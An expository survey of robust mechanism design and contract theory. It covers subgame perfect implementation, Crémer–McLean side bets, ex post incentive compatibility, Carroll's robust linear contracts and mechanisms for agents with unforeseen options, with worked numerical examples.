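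The mechanism works only if the king will cut the baby one time in a hundred, after he has learned who its mother is. Aghion and colleagues make the same objection to approximate implementation in general, which requires the designer to be committed to carrying out outcomes that everyone knows are very wasteful. They also note that the results can fail if agents' preferences over lotteries depart even slightly from expected utility.

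Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima later found a version that doesn't require agents to predict one another's choices exactly. Agents first make reports that have only a tiny chance of affecting the outcome, under rules that make honesty the best choice. They then report again, say a hundred times, and each report decides one-hundredth of the outcome. Whoever is first to depart from the opening reports pays a small fine. If the whole outcome is worth 100, a lie in the first of the hundred reports can gain at most 1, so a fine of 2 deters it. Once agents see that nobody will lie in the first report, the same argument applies to the second, and so on to the last. When Martin Sefton and Abdullah Yavas tested a mechanism of this type in 1996, many players did not reason through all the steps.

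Even these methods can implement only *ordinal* rules, which change the outcome only when somebody's preferences between outcomes or lotteries change. This is because agents whose preferences are the same in two states will play the same way in both. Maskin and Sjöström point out that this excludes rules that add up how strongly people feel, such as utilitarian ones.

### Small doubts and large fines

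Hart and Moore's contract assumes that both sides know the item's quality for certain. Aghion and colleagues examine what happens if each side has only a very reliable signal of it. Suppose high and low quality are equally likely, the buyer's signal is wrong about once in 10,000 cases, the seller's is wrong about once in 100, and the seller expects the buyer to be honest.

The buyer sees high quality but announces "low". The seller also saw high quality, but concludes that the buyer must have seen low. Since the buyer's signal is much more reliable, the seller now thinks the quality is about 99.5 per cent likely to be low. A challenge would probably fail, so the seller accepts 10, and the buyer gains 4 by lying. Truth-telling is therefore not an equilibrium. Aghion and colleagues show that making the errors rarer does not help, and that no sequence of equilibria approaches honesty as the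 errors vanish, even if agents may choose at random.

A slightly different pattern of errors also produces an equilibrium in which the buyer always announces "low" and the seller never challenges. Their general theorem covers every sequential mechanism with finitely many states and strategies. If the mechanism implements a rule that is not Maskin monotonic, an arbitrarily small doubt about the state can create an equilibrium with a wrong outcome. Such a mechanism always has a bad Nash equilibrium that depends on an empty threat, and a little doubt can make the threat credible. The additional rules that a mechanism can implement by having players move in stages are therefore the ones vulnerable to small doubts.

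Robustness depends on which doubts the designer has to allow for. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016) objects that many rules in everyday use violate monotonicity, such as paying more to workers who have better outside offers. It considers only doubts under which each agent knows its own preferences better than anyone else. This restriction is reasonable, but Hart and Moore's contract still fails under it, because a seller who expects honesty has even more reason to believe a false announcement of "low" if the buyer knows the value for certain.

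Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, had buyers and sellers play Moore and Repullo's mechanism in the laboratory. It failed to produce truth-telling in a substantial number of cases, even though both sides knew the item's value perfectly.

Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, attribute the problem to the large fines. Players retaliated against those who challenged them, even when the challenge was legitimate. Retaliation could be tempting under Hart and Moore's contract. A buyer who has lied about an item worth 14 and been challenged loses only 1 by refusing the item, while the refusal lowers the seller's payoff by 17, from 15 to −2.

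The contract can still work if the risk of refusal is small. The seller gets 10 by letting the lie pass, so challenging is worthwhile only if the chance of a refusal is below about 29 per cent. The buyer gains 4 from a lie that goes unchallenged and loses 1 from one that is challenged, so the buyer gains on average by lying if the chance of a challenge is below 80 per cent. A buyer with no desire for revenge may therefore lie because the seller fears that other buyers would want it. Fehr and colleagues extended the theory to include a desire to return good or bad treatment, and used the extended theory to design a mechanism that achieved high rates of truth-telling.

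Maskin and Sjöström describe another difficulty with the fines. Many mechanisms deter lies by threatening outcomes that are bad for everyone, such as destroying useful goods. If the agents can negotiate a better outcome when it is time to carry out the threat, they have less reason to fear it. This makes implementation considerably harder with only two agents, though the general results seem to survive in economic settings with three or more.

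### Would more capable agents make these mechanisms more reliable?

The theorems assume agents who already reason without error, so they don't directly show what happens as agents improve. That has to be inferred from how each mechanism works.

Better search should help where agents miss the predicted outcome because they cannot work backwards through the stages, or doubt that the others can. Two agents who can both solve Hart and Moore's contract, and who know this about each other, have one less reason to depart from the prediction. Better search should make little difference in a second-price auction, since a bidder only needs to see that bidding their true value is safe.

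Better reasoning should not remove the problem that Aghion and colleagues found in 2012, because nobody in their example makes a mistake. The buyer's lie succeeds because the seller draws the conclusion that would be correct if the buyer were honest. Better information would make the doubts smaller, but the theorem applies to doubts of any size. If only the buyer's information improves, the seller has more reason to defer to the buyer.

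Retaliation can also be rational. If a buyer cares about punishing the seller, refusing the item may be the best choice by the buyer's own objective, and greater skill will not change that. An agent that cares only about its payments would be easier to predict here, but the designer would have to know that the agent has this objective, and the designer's aim was to avoid needing such knowledge.

Agents may be harder to predict when they know more about the other players. Maskin and Sjöström report that in experiments with repeated games, players seem more likely to reach a Nash equilibrium when they do not know one another's payoffs. They suggest that an opponent whose payoffs are unknown may be too difficult to manipulate. If so, a more capable player might try to manipulate that opponent anyway.

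More capable agents may also be better at finding equilibria that the designer overlooked. In Serrano's example with two states, agents who consider only their own reports might tell the truth out of habit, and the mechanism would appear to work. Agents who notice that they both get 2 by lying, and can each expect the other to notice it, have a reason to lie. Tests on less capable agents would then give the designer false confidence, so proving that no bad equilibrium exists becomes more valuable as agents improve.

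## What can be guaranteed without knowing what the agents believe?

Many of the mechanisms in the last section relied on agents knowing one another's preferences. More often, an agent knows only its own preferences and has beliefs about everyone else's. A designer who knows those beliefs exactly can exploit them.

### Selling with side bets

*Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (Carroll, 2018) gives an example with two bidders for one object. Each bidder knows their own value for it, which lies between 0 and 1. Half the time the two values are identical. Otherwise they are independent, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely. Neither bidder knows which case applies. Whoever reports the higher value gets the object and pays the amount they reported, and a coin toss settles ties. Each bidder must also accept a side bet, which pays them 1 if the two reports match and costs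 them 1 if they differ.

An honest bidder makes no profit on the object and breaks even on the bet, so they are just willing to take part. A bidder who reports a lower value may pay less for the object but is certain to lose the bet, which costs more than they could save. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and the seller collects the object's full value to the higher bidder, which is 0.58 on average, compared with 0.42 in a second-price auction with no minimum price.

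Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in 1988 that this trick works in most cases where bidders' values are correlated. In those cases, a bidder's value affects what they believe about their rivals, so the seller can offer each type of bidder a bet that breaks even by that type's beliefs and loses by any other type's. Carroll notes that Crémer and McLean meant the result as a comment on economists' models, not as advice to sellers.

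Suppose the bidders think their values match 49 per cent of the time instead of 50. Each expects to lose 0.02 on the bet and gain nothing on the object, so both stay away and the seller earns nothing. The seller could pay each bidder 0.05 to enter and still earn 0.48. But if the bidders thought the chance of a match was 40 per cent, the seller would have to pay each of them 0.20 and would earn only 0.18.

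Better-informed bidders cost the seller more. If both bidders can find out whether their values match before deciding whether to enter, they will enter only when the values match. The seller then receives 0.5 on average for the object and pays out 2 on the bets.

### Wilson's demand and the space of beliefs

The side bets work only if the probabilities behind them are *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. The economist Robert Wilson objected to relying on such assumptions. *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2012) quotes his 1985 demand for "belief-free" trading rules, which are designed without using the probabilities that agents are commonly known to hold. In 1987 Wilson added that he expected game theory to progress through "successive reductions in the base of common knowledge".

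Meeting this demand requires a way to describe what agents might believe. A bidder has beliefs about a rival's value, about the rival's beliefs, about the rival's beliefs about the bidder's beliefs, and so on. This infinite list is called a *belief hierarchy*. In 1967–68, John Harsanyi introduced a compact way to represent it, called a *type space*. Each type consists of a *payoff type*, which is what the agent knows about payoffs, and a probability distribution over the other agents' types. Because those types also include beliefs, a few types can generate the whole hierarchy.

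Most models allow only one belief for each payoff type, so anyone who learned Ann's value for a painting would also know everything she believes about Ben. A larger type space might include two types of Ann who value the painting at 100 and 60 but have the same beliefs about Ben. Every side bet looks equally good to both, so the seller can't use bets to tell them apart. Bergemann and Morris credit Zvika Neeman with showing in 2004 that full extraction fails when beliefs don't reveal values.

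### Honesty under every belief

A rule is *ex post incentive compatible* if no agent would regret an honest report after learning the other agents' types, provided the others were honest too. *Robust mechanism design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2005) shows that this condition is equivalent to partial implementation on every type space whenever the designer wants a single outcome for each combination of payoff types.

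If honesty is best against every combination of the others' types, it is also best on average, whatever probabilities an agent assigns to those combinations. Conversely, suppose a rule keeps an agent honest whatever it believes. The agent might be certain that the others have a particular combination of types, so honesty must be best against that combination. The same is true of every other combination.

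When agents know their own preferences, the condition means that truth-telling is a dominant strategy. The second-price auction satisfies it, so learning about rivals gives a bidder no reason to lie.

The equivalence also holds when the designer can use any money payments and agents value money at a constant rate. It can fail if the payments must balance or if the designer would accept several outcomes. Carroll gives an example with several acceptable outcomes, based on Bergemann and Morris. In our retelling, the designer chooses among three projects, A, B and C, each of which can run in summer or winter. The designer wants the season that Ben prefers, and will accept either A or B if Ann is ambitious but only C if she is cautious.

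| Agent | A, summer | A, winter | B, summer | B, winter | C, summer | C, winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, ambitious | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann, cautious | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben, prefers summer | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben, prefers winter | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No rule based only on reports of these payoff types makes honesty a dominant strategy. An ambitious Ann could get a payoff of 0 by claiming to be cautious, so the rule must give her A in summer and B in winter. But then a Ben who prefers summer gets 1 by saying so but 2 by claiming to prefer winter.

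The designer can instead let Ann pick the project and then let Ben pick the season. Ben always gains 1 by picking the season he prefers. An ambitious Ann picks A if she thinks Ben probably prefers summer, and B if she thinks he probably prefers winter. Either way she expects at least 0.5, more than the 0 she would get from C. Her choice between A and B depends on her beliefs, but the designer doesn't need to know them to predict that she won't pick C.

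### When the designer is almost right

Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2021), in *Uncertainty in Mechanism Design*, consider only agents' beliefs that are close to the designer's estimate, rather than every possible belief. In their main example, an agent's belief gives weight 1 − ε to that estimate and weight ε to any other distribution. The mechanism must keep the agent honest under every such belief.

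Lopomo and colleagues prove that, however small ε is, only ex post incentive compatible mechanisms qualify. The proof assumes that types with nearly the same value share a rich enough set of possible beliefs, and that a higher report never lowers an agent's chance of getting the object.

The size of the bets partly explains this. If two types' beliefs about an event differ by one percentage point, a bet on that event needs stakes of 100 to make their expected payoffs differ by 1. An error of one percentage point in the designer's estimate of those beliefs then shifts expected payoffs also by 1, which is as large as the difference the designer is trying to detect.

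The side bets in Carroll's example can survive a small error because neighbouring types have very different beliefs. A bidder with a value of 0.50 thinks there is an even chance that the rival's value is exactly 0.50, while a bidder with a value of 0.51 gives this no chance. The theorem also requires honesty to be exactly optimal. If the payments are moderate and ε is tiny, an agent can gain only a tiny amount by lying. Many people would not bother, but a more capable agent might find such gains and take them.

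### Excluding unwanted outcomes

Ex post incentive compatibility makes honesty an equilibrium, but there may be other equilibria. Bergemann and Morris (2003), in *Robust Implementation*, give an example in which two agents want the same outcome. Each gets 3 if both report truthfully, 1 if both lie and 0 if only one lies. It is therefore also an equilibrium for both agents always to lie, whatever they believe about each other's types.

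*Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms* (Bergemann and Morris, 2009) identifies when a designer can rule out every bad outcome, whatever the agents believe. One of its examples is an auction in which each bidder has a private signal between 0 and 1, such as an expert's opinion of a painting. A bidder's value for the painting is their own signal plus a weight γ times the sum of the other bidders' signals.

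Suppose three bidders have signals of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and γ is 0.4. The painting is worth 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 1.16, to the bidder with the highest signal. Whoever reports the highest signal wins the auction. They pay what the painting would be worth to them if their own signal equalled the second-highest report, which is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.96. If the bidder with a signal of 0.6 exaggerated it to win, they would pay 1.24 for a painting worth 1.04 to them. Each bidder therefore does best to report their true signal if the others do.

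It may not be best if the others lie. Suppose they understate their signals by a total of 0.4. The auction then underestimates the painting's value to the remaining bidder by 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, and that bidder does best by overstating their own signal by 0.16. In general,

best report = own signal + γ × (sum of the others' signals − sum of the others' reports).

Bergemann and Morris make this the only best report by altering the auction slightly, so that with a small probability a bidder's chance of winning rises smoothly with their report.

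Suppose the bidders are rational and this is common knowledge, but the designer knows nothing else about their beliefs. A report can differ from the bidder's signal by at most 1, so two rivals can misstate theirs by at most 2 in total. With γ at 0.4, no rational bidder will then misstate their own signal by more than 0.4 × 2, or 0.8. Once everyone realises this, the rivals' total is at most 1.6, and no bidder will misstate their signal by more than 0.4 × 1.6, or 0.64. Each further round of reasoning multiplies the largest possible misstatement by 2γ.

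| γ | Largest lie after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.006 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With n bidders the multiplier is γ(n − 1), so lies shrink to zero only if γ < 1/(n − 1), which is the condition Bergemann and Morris state. The limit is 1/2 for three bidders and 1/3 for four, so a weight of 0.4 meets the condition with three bidders but not with four.

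At or above the threshold, no mechanism can guarantee the intended outcome for every belief the agents might hold. Suppose γ is 0.6. One bidder has a signal of 0.8 and is certain that both rivals have signals of 0.25. Another has a signal of 0.2 and is certain that both rivals have signals of 0.75. Both therefore value the painting at 1.1. Bergemann and Morris show that beliefs like these can make all types behave alike under any rules. The elaborate devices of implementation theory, such as asking agents to name whole numbers, don't prevent this.

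These beliefs are odd, since bidders with high signals are sure that their rivals' signals are low, and bidders with low signals are sure that their rivals' are high. In a public-goods model with the same formula for the best report, Bergemann and Morris found that the failure depends on such beliefs. If all agents derive their beliefs from one shared distribution, a *common prior*, every equilibrium gives the right outcome for any γ between 0 and 1. The threshold therefore matters only if the designer can't assume a common prior.

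Below the threshold, the guarantee may require many rounds of reasoning. With three bidders and γ at 0.49, bringing the largest lie below 0.01 takes 228 rounds. The forecast is more reliable when the agents can reason that far and know that the others can too.

### Forecasting without knowing the information

Forecasters often have to predict play in a game whose rules they can't choose. They may know the payoffs but not what the players have learned about the state of the world or about one another. *Bayes correlated equilibrium* describes everything that could happen in this case.

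A Bayes correlated equilibrium is a pattern of actions and states that a mediator could produce by seeing the state and privately recommending an action to each player. No player can gain by departing from their recommendation, given what it reveals. Bergemann and Morris proved in the 2010s that these patterns are exactly the ones that can arise in equilibrium under some information. A mediator can reproduce any such equilibrium by recommending the actions players would have taken given what they learned. Conversely, any Bayes correlated equilibrium can arise when the information players receive is the mediator's recommendations.

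Denti and Ravid (2023), in *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention*, give an example in which Ann and Bob each invest in project A or project B. Each project is equally likely to be the better one. If both fund the better project, each gets 2. If both fund the worse one, each gets 1. If they choose different projects, both get 0. They could also leave their money in the market, but that always pays slightly less.

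The lowest average payoff in equilibrium depends on what they know.

| What Ann and Bob know | Lowest equilibrium payoff for each |
|---|---|
| Nothing about which project is better | 0.75 |
| Which project is better | 0.67 |
| The worst possible combination of private hints | 0.60 |

If they know nothing, the worst equilibrium is for each to pick a project by tossing a coin. If they know which project is better, the worst equilibrium is for each to fund the better one with probability 1/3. In the last row, there is a 60 per cent chance that the mediator tells both to fund the worse project. Otherwise, it tells them to fund different projects. If Ann is told to fund A, there is a 60 per cent chance that Bob was told the same. A is then the worse project and is worth 1 to her if they both fund it, so following the advice is worth 0.6 on average. If she switches to B, she matches Bob 40 per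 cent of the time, and B is then equally likely to be worth 1 or 2, so switching is also worth 0.6.

A forecaster who knows only the payoffs can say that Ann and Bob will each average between 0.6 and 2. Ann and Bob can do worse with partial information about which project is better than with full information or none, so a forecaster who considered only those two cases would set the minimum too high.

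Denti and Ravid show that the minimum can drop further, to as low as 0.5 after costs, if the players have to pay for their information. The forecast also assumes that the players' beliefs are consistent with one another. If Ann is sure that Bob will fund A, while Bob is sure that Ann will fund B, both get 0.

A seller can use the same approach to choose an auction. Carroll describes work on auctions where the object is worth the same to every bidder and the seller doesn't know what the bidders have learned about its value. Benjamin Brooks and Songzi Du found the auction with the highest guaranteed average revenue. It gives each bidder a chance of winning proportional to their bid and sometimes withholds the object. Among a class of standard formats, the first-price auction has the best guarantee.

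### The price of robustness

For many problems, the only ex post incentive compatible rules are trivial ones, which ignore what the agents report. *The Limits of Ex-Post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) proves this for a broad class of settings in which each agent's signal has several dimensions and affects the other agents' values. For example, an expert might report separately on a painting's authenticity and its condition.

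The difficulty is partly geometric. With a one-dimensional signal, the designer can set a payment that leaves an agent indifferent at the exact point where the decision should change. With two dimensions, the decision changes along a curve, and the payments would have to leave the agent indifferent along all of it. This would have to hold for every agent at once, whatever the others' signals. Bergemann and Morris mention exceptions in some auctions where bidders don't care what their rivals get, and in settings where all the agents want the same outcome.

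Accepting a slightly wrong outcome helps less here than in the last section, where it let a designer implement almost any rule. In models like the three-bidder auction, Bergemann and Morris found that γ must still be below the threshold. Approximation does have one advantage. *The Robustness of Robust Implementation* (Meyer-ter-Vehn and Morris, 2010) finds that a mechanism that robustly achieves almost the right outcome still works after small changes to the environment, whereas exact ex post implementation may not.

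Robustness sometimes costs a seller nothing. Carroll describes a 2007 result by Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely about a seller who knows how bidders' values are distributed but not what the bidders believe about one another. If the seller wants the highest revenue under the worst possible beliefs, and the distribution meets a regularity condition, no auction beats the best dominant-strategy one. Without that condition, a seller who chooses a dominant-strategy auction may be giving up revenue. Chung and Ely found a case in which, whatever the bidders believed, a seller who guessed those beliefs correctly could earn more from an auction with side bets.

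Novikov describes earlier Soviet researchers who judged mechanisms by their worst case. They represented unknown types as a set of possibilities without probabilities, and ranked mechanisms by the result each guaranteed over that set. A designer who uses this criterion makes no use of evidence about beliefs, even when that evidence is good.

Requiring dominant strategies can also leave the agents worse off. Suppose two voters disagree, and each gets 1 from their own favourite, 0 from the other's favourite and 0.8 from a compromise. When voters may have any preferences, essentially the only dominant-strategy rules let a randomly chosen voter decide, which gives each voter here 0.5 on average. Tilman Börgers and Doug Smith proposed a rule, which Carroll also describes, that lets voters seek a compromise but allows either of them to insist on the random choice. Whatever they believe, neither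 voter can expect less than 0.5, and both get 0.8 if they agree on the compromise.

Carroll's more basic objection to ex post implementation, when one agent's information affects another's payoff, is that the designer can be ignorant of the agents' beliefs but must still know exactly what kinds of information about payoffs each agent might have. In the painting auction, the designer has to know that each bidder holds a single signal and how much weight each bidder gives to the others' signals. The model has no type for a bidder who has also learned that the painting is stolen, or for one who can do something the designer never considered.

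## What can be guaranteed when the agent has options the designer has not thought of?

A designer who suspects that the agent has unforeseen options can either choose a form of pay that gives an acceptable result whatever the agent can do, or get the agent to reveal what it has thought of. The first approach starts from the lower bound that known options set on the agent's payoff, since a suitable contract can tie the designer's result to that bound.

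### Paying a share of output

*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) models a designer who hires an agent to produce something of value. Each action the agent can take has a cost to the agent and a probability distribution over output. The designer sees the output but not the action, and pays the agent a non-negative amount that depends on the output. The designer knows the agent can take any action in a set A₀, but the agent may also have other actions, and the designer has no idea how likely any of those are to be available. A contract's *guarantee* is the designer's lowest expected profit across all possible action sets that contain A₀.

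Suppose the contract gives the agent a share s of output. Let U₀ be the highest payoff, meaning expected pay minus cost, that a known action would give the agent. Whatever the agent does, its payoff will be at least U₀. Costs are never negative, so its expected pay must also be at least U₀. For every s that the agent receives, the designer keeps 1 − s. Therefore

designer's expected profit ≥ ((1 − s)/s) × U₀.

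Take a single known action with an expected output of 100 and a cost of 25.

| Agent's share | Agent's payoff from the known action | Designer's guarantee | Designer's profit if the agent takes the known action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| 0.4 | 15 | 22.5 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 35 | 23.3 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 16.7 | 25 |

A 0.25 share of the 100 units of output just covers the agent's cost of 25, so it would be the best choice if the agent's only alternative were to do nothing. But the agent nets 0 from the known action, so it would prefer an unforeseen action that produced 1 unit of output for free and paid it 0.25. The designer would be left with 0.75. A larger share makes the agent harder to draw away from the known action but leaves the designer with less. Carroll shows that with one known action, the best share is the square root of cost divided by output.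 Here that share is 0.5, and it guarantees the designer (√100 − √25)², or 25.

At a share of 0.5, the worst case is a free shortcut that produces just over 50. The agent earns just over 25 from it, so the agent drops the known action and the designer's profit falls from 50 to just over 25. The agent would not take a free shortcut that produced less than 50. If the agent instead discovers a way to produce 150 at a cost of 30, it will use that method, and the designer will earn 75.

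### Why linear contracts are best

A *linear* contract pays the agent a fixed share of output. Other contracts can reward unforeseen actions that hurt the designer. Suppose the known action costs the agent 25 and is equally likely to produce 50 or 150. A bonus of 100 for an output of 150 or more gives the agent expected pay of 50 for this action, the same as a half share of output. Suppose the agent can also take a free gamble, unknown to the designer, that produces 150 with a probability of 26 per cent and otherwise nothing. Under the bonus contract, the gamble is worth 26 to the agent and the known action is worth 25 after its cost, so the agent gambles and the designer earns 13 on average. Under the half share, the gamble is worth 19.5, so the agent stays with the known action and the designer earns 50 on average.

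Carroll proves that no contract has a better guarantee than the best linear one by turning any other contract into a linear one whose guarantee is at least as good. Under a given contract, every possible action is a point in some region of a graph with expected output on the horizontal axis and expected pay on the vertical axis. The designer knows only that the agent's expected pay will be at least U₀, so the guarantee is the lowest profit at any point in the region where expected pay is at least U₀. For the bonus contract, the lowest-profit point is a gamble with an expected output of 37.5 and expected pay of 25, which leaves a profit of 12.5.

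In this case, the straight line that touches the edge of the region at that point starts at zero and passes through an output of 150 and pay of 100, so it represents a contract that pays the agent two-thirds of output. The line is never below the old contract, so the agent's payoff from the known action cannot fall, and here it rises from 25 to 41.7. Along the line, anything that gives the agent more also gives the designer more, so the guarantee rises too, from 12.5 to 20.8. Lowering the agent's share to a half then raises the guarantee to 25. For some contracts the line includes a fixed payment, which the designer can drop without affecting the agent's choice.

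The guarantees are the same even if the agent has at most one action the designer hasn't thought of, as long as that action could be anything. If the designer could be sure that unforeseen actions resemble the known ones, another contract might do better.

When the designer knows everything about the agent's options, a linear contract can earn the designer less than the best contract. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example in which the best contract earns the designer 3.5 and the best linear contract earns 3. With n possible actions, the best contract can earn up to n times as much as the best linear one. But contracts tailored to full knowledge are sensitive to small errors, and may even pay the agent less for a better result. If the agent in the example might have unforeseen actions, the tailored contract guarantees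 the designer 0.67 by Carroll's formulas, while the best linear contract guarantees 1.07.

Carroll's *Robust Incentives for Effort* applies the same method to experts who must work to learn something. The best contract is again close to linear. The designer pays the expert a fraction of what a recommended decision would have earned, adjusted for how events turned out.

### What the guarantee needs

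The output in Carroll's model is whatever the designer values. If the designer pays for a proxy instead, the guarantee covers only the proxy. For example, a firm that pays its sales staff a share of recorded sales gets a guarantee about recorded sales, but not about whether the staff mislead customers.

The designer must also know the worst possible output. In the example, output can't fall below zero. If an unforeseen action could instead cause a loss of up to 44, then by Carroll's formulas the best contract guarantees only 5 instead of 25. If the loss could exceed about 56, no contract guarantees a profit. The agent's private gains must also be limited. If an unforeseen action could bring the agent a benefit of up to 11 besides its pay, the best guarantee falls to 16. If the benefit could reach 75, which is everything the known action would add, no contract guarantees anything. Carroll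 therefore says the model doesn't suit cases where the agent might be able to steal all the output.

The agent's pay can't go below zero, because many agents couldn't afford that. If this agent could pay in advance, the designer could charge it 75 for the right to keep all the output, and so be guaranteed 75.

Finally, the guarantee requires the agent to maximise its expected pay minus its costs. If imperfect search leaves it e short of its best known payoff, the guarantee falls by e × (1 − s)/s. An agent that wants something else, such as to ruin a competitor, may choose an action that pays it very little. Most AI providers now charge by subscription or by the amount of text, but Dütting and colleagues suggest that firms pay AI agents by results, such as the profit from a marketing campaign. The money would go to the provider, so the guarantee would hold only if the system acted to maximise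 the provider's pay.

### Random shares, searches and teams

The designer can usually do better than any fixed contract by drawing the agent's share of output at random and announcing it before the agent acts. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025) find the best way to draw it in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*. If the agent has a known action that produces 100 at a cost of 25, the share should be drawn from between 0 and about 0.62, with higher shares more likely. This guarantees an average profit of about 38, compared with 25 under the best fixed contract.

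Randomising the share helps because a shortcut does the most harm when it is only just good enough to tempt the agent, and how good it must be depends on the share. A free shortcut that produces just over 50 halves the designer's profit when the share is 0.5. If the share is 0.6, the agent ignores the shortcut. If the share is 0.3, the agent takes it, but the designer keeps about 35. No set of unforeseen actions does the most harm at every share. Randomising raises the guarantee by a larger proportion when the known action is barely worthwhile. If that action has a cost of 90, for example, the guarantee rises from 0.26 to about 2.

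Each contract in the draw should still be linear, so the argument for linear contracts still holds. But the guarantee improves only if the agent's options are fixed before the draw. If the agent looks for new options after learning its share, it may find the one that does the most harm at that share, so the designer is again guaranteed only 25.

Linear contracts are no longer best when the agent searches through several projects. *Robust Contracting for Sequential Search* (Durandard, Vaidya and Xu, 2025) studies an agent that pays to find out what each project yields, stops when it likes, and hands over one result. Suppose the designer knows of only one project, which costs 25 to investigate and is equally likely to yield 200 or nothing. The best linear contract, again a half share, guarantees the designer 50. A debt-like contract, which gives the designer the first 150 of whatever the agent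 hands over and the agent the rest, guarantees 75. That is the full expected gain from the known project after the cost of investigating it.

Under the half share, the danger is a safe, free project that yields just over 100. The agent is then certain of just over 50, and investigating the known project would add less than the 25 it costs, on average. So the agent stops, and the designer gets about 50. Under the debt contract, the safe project pays the agent nothing, so it has no reason to stop. The known project pays it 25 on average, just enough to cover the cost, so the designer would set the debt slightly below 150 to make continuing worthwhile.

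The same debt contract would guarantee nothing in Carroll's original model, where the agent acts only once. A free gamble with a 1 per cent chance of yielding 200 would pay the agent 0.5 on average, and the agent would choose it over the known project. An agent that can search would try the gamble and, if it failed, go on to the known project. So even a designer who does not know what the agent might find has to know whether it can keep searching after its first attempt.

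With several agents, the first step of Carroll's derivation can fail, because extra options can leave all the agents worse off. Walton and Carroll (2022), in *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, ask when linear contracts remain best for a designer who hires a whole organisation. Their main condition is that if a change of contract raises expected pay for everything the organisation might have done, and lowers it for something it would not have done, the organisation still does not do that thing. When the designer hires a supervisor who hires a worker, the condition holds if the supervisor knows all the worker's options. If the supervisor knows no more than the designer and also plans for the worst case, the condition can fail, and a linear contract may not be best.

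### Why the designer can't simply ask

A designer who knew all the agent's actions could do better than Carroll's guarantee. For example, a designer who knew about the free shortcut that produces 50 could offer the agent a tiny share of the output. The agent would take the shortcut, and the designer would keep nearly all of the 50.

Carroll proves that the designer can't improve the guarantee by offering several contracts and letting the agent use its knowledge to choose among them. Suppose an agent with only the known actions would pick contract A, and an action the designer hasn't thought of makes A turn out badly for the designer. An agent that has this action will switch from A to another contract only if the other contract pays at least as much for taking it, which is no better for the designer.

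The designer might instead ask the agent to describe its options, but that requires some idea of what to ask about. *Unawareness* means not having conceived of a possibility, which is different from being unsure whether it holds. Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, imagine a contractor who tells a client that workers digging near a railway station may or may not find an unexploded bomb from the Second World War. The statement is true whatever happens, so it gives no information about whether there is a bomb. But a client who had never thought of bombs can now ask what it would cost to deal with one. Before, the client could not have put that question in the tender or noticed that the contractor was avoiding it.

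In the direct mechanisms of the earlier sections, agents report their types, so the designer needs a list of possible types and an outcome for each combination. A designer who is unaware of some types can't write that list. Pram and Schipper instead have the designer commit to the principle of choosing the outcome with the highest total value, given everything revealed by the end. A court could check afterwards whether the designer did so.

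Rules under which everyone reports once fail even in a simple sale. Suppose two people bid for a farm in a second-price auction. The first values it at 2 and has realised that film companies might hire the barn. The second hasn't thought of this and values the farm at 1, but would value it at 3 if she had. If the first bidder keeps quiet, he wins, pays 1 and gains 1. If he mentions the barn before the auction, she bids 3 and wins, and he gains nothing. So he keeps quiet and gets the farm, even though she would value it more if she knew about the barn. Mentioning the barn in his sealed bid wouldn't change the result, because she couldn't revise hers.

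### Repeated elaboration

Pram and Schipper's mechanism lets agents revise their reports after learning what others have thought of. It has four steps.

1. Each agent reports its type in as much detail as it chooses. A contractor, for example, lists the items that affect its costs, with a figure for each.
2. A mediator combines the items that anyone has mentioned and announces the list to everyone.
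3. Each agent extends its report to cover the whole list. It can't change its earlier figures but may add new items.
4. The mediator and the agents repeat the second and third steps until nobody has anything to add. The designer then chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value and sets the payments.

In one of their examples, the first contractor lists items A and B at 23 and 41, for a total of 64. The second lists B at 38 and C, which the first missed, at 29, for a total of 67. The combined list has all three items, so the first contractor adds 16 for C, which brings its total to 80. In a one-shot auction, the contractors would have bid on two different incomplete versions of the job, and the first would have based its bid on a cost of 64, when the whole job would cost it 80.

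The payments have two parts. One follows the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule and makes it worthwhile to report accurate values for the items on the list. The other is a bonus for the first agent to mention everything on the final list, paid only if one agent did so alone. The bonus equals the most that agent could have lost within the mechanism by speaking up, across all values the agents might have. The other agents pay for it in equal shares.

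In the farm example, the bonus is 1. If the first bidder mentions the barn, the second raises her report from 1 to 3, wins, and pays 2 for the farm plus the bonus of 1. The first bidder receives 1, the same as he would have gained by keeping quiet. Pram and Schipper prove that at every stage, an agent does at least as well by being honest as by doing anything else it can think of at that stage, whatever the others do. Honest agents need only three rounds: one to report, one to extend their reports and one to confirm them.

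The bonuses only move money between agents, and Pram and Schipper give a version of the mechanism that never needs outside funds. They conclude that unforeseen problems alone do not excuse going over budget.

### Iterated revelation

*Iterated Revelation* (Piermont, 2024) studies a designer who relies on one expert and cannot reward the expert with money, only through the choice of contract. In the main example, an investor chooses among three assets on a broker's advice. The exchange rate is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, and the investor has not thought of making the choice depend on it.

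| Contract | Investor's average payoff | Broker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always the second asset | 3 | 2 |
| First asset if the rate is favourable, otherwise the second | 5 | 1 |
| Third asset if the rate is favourable, otherwise the second | 4 | 3 |

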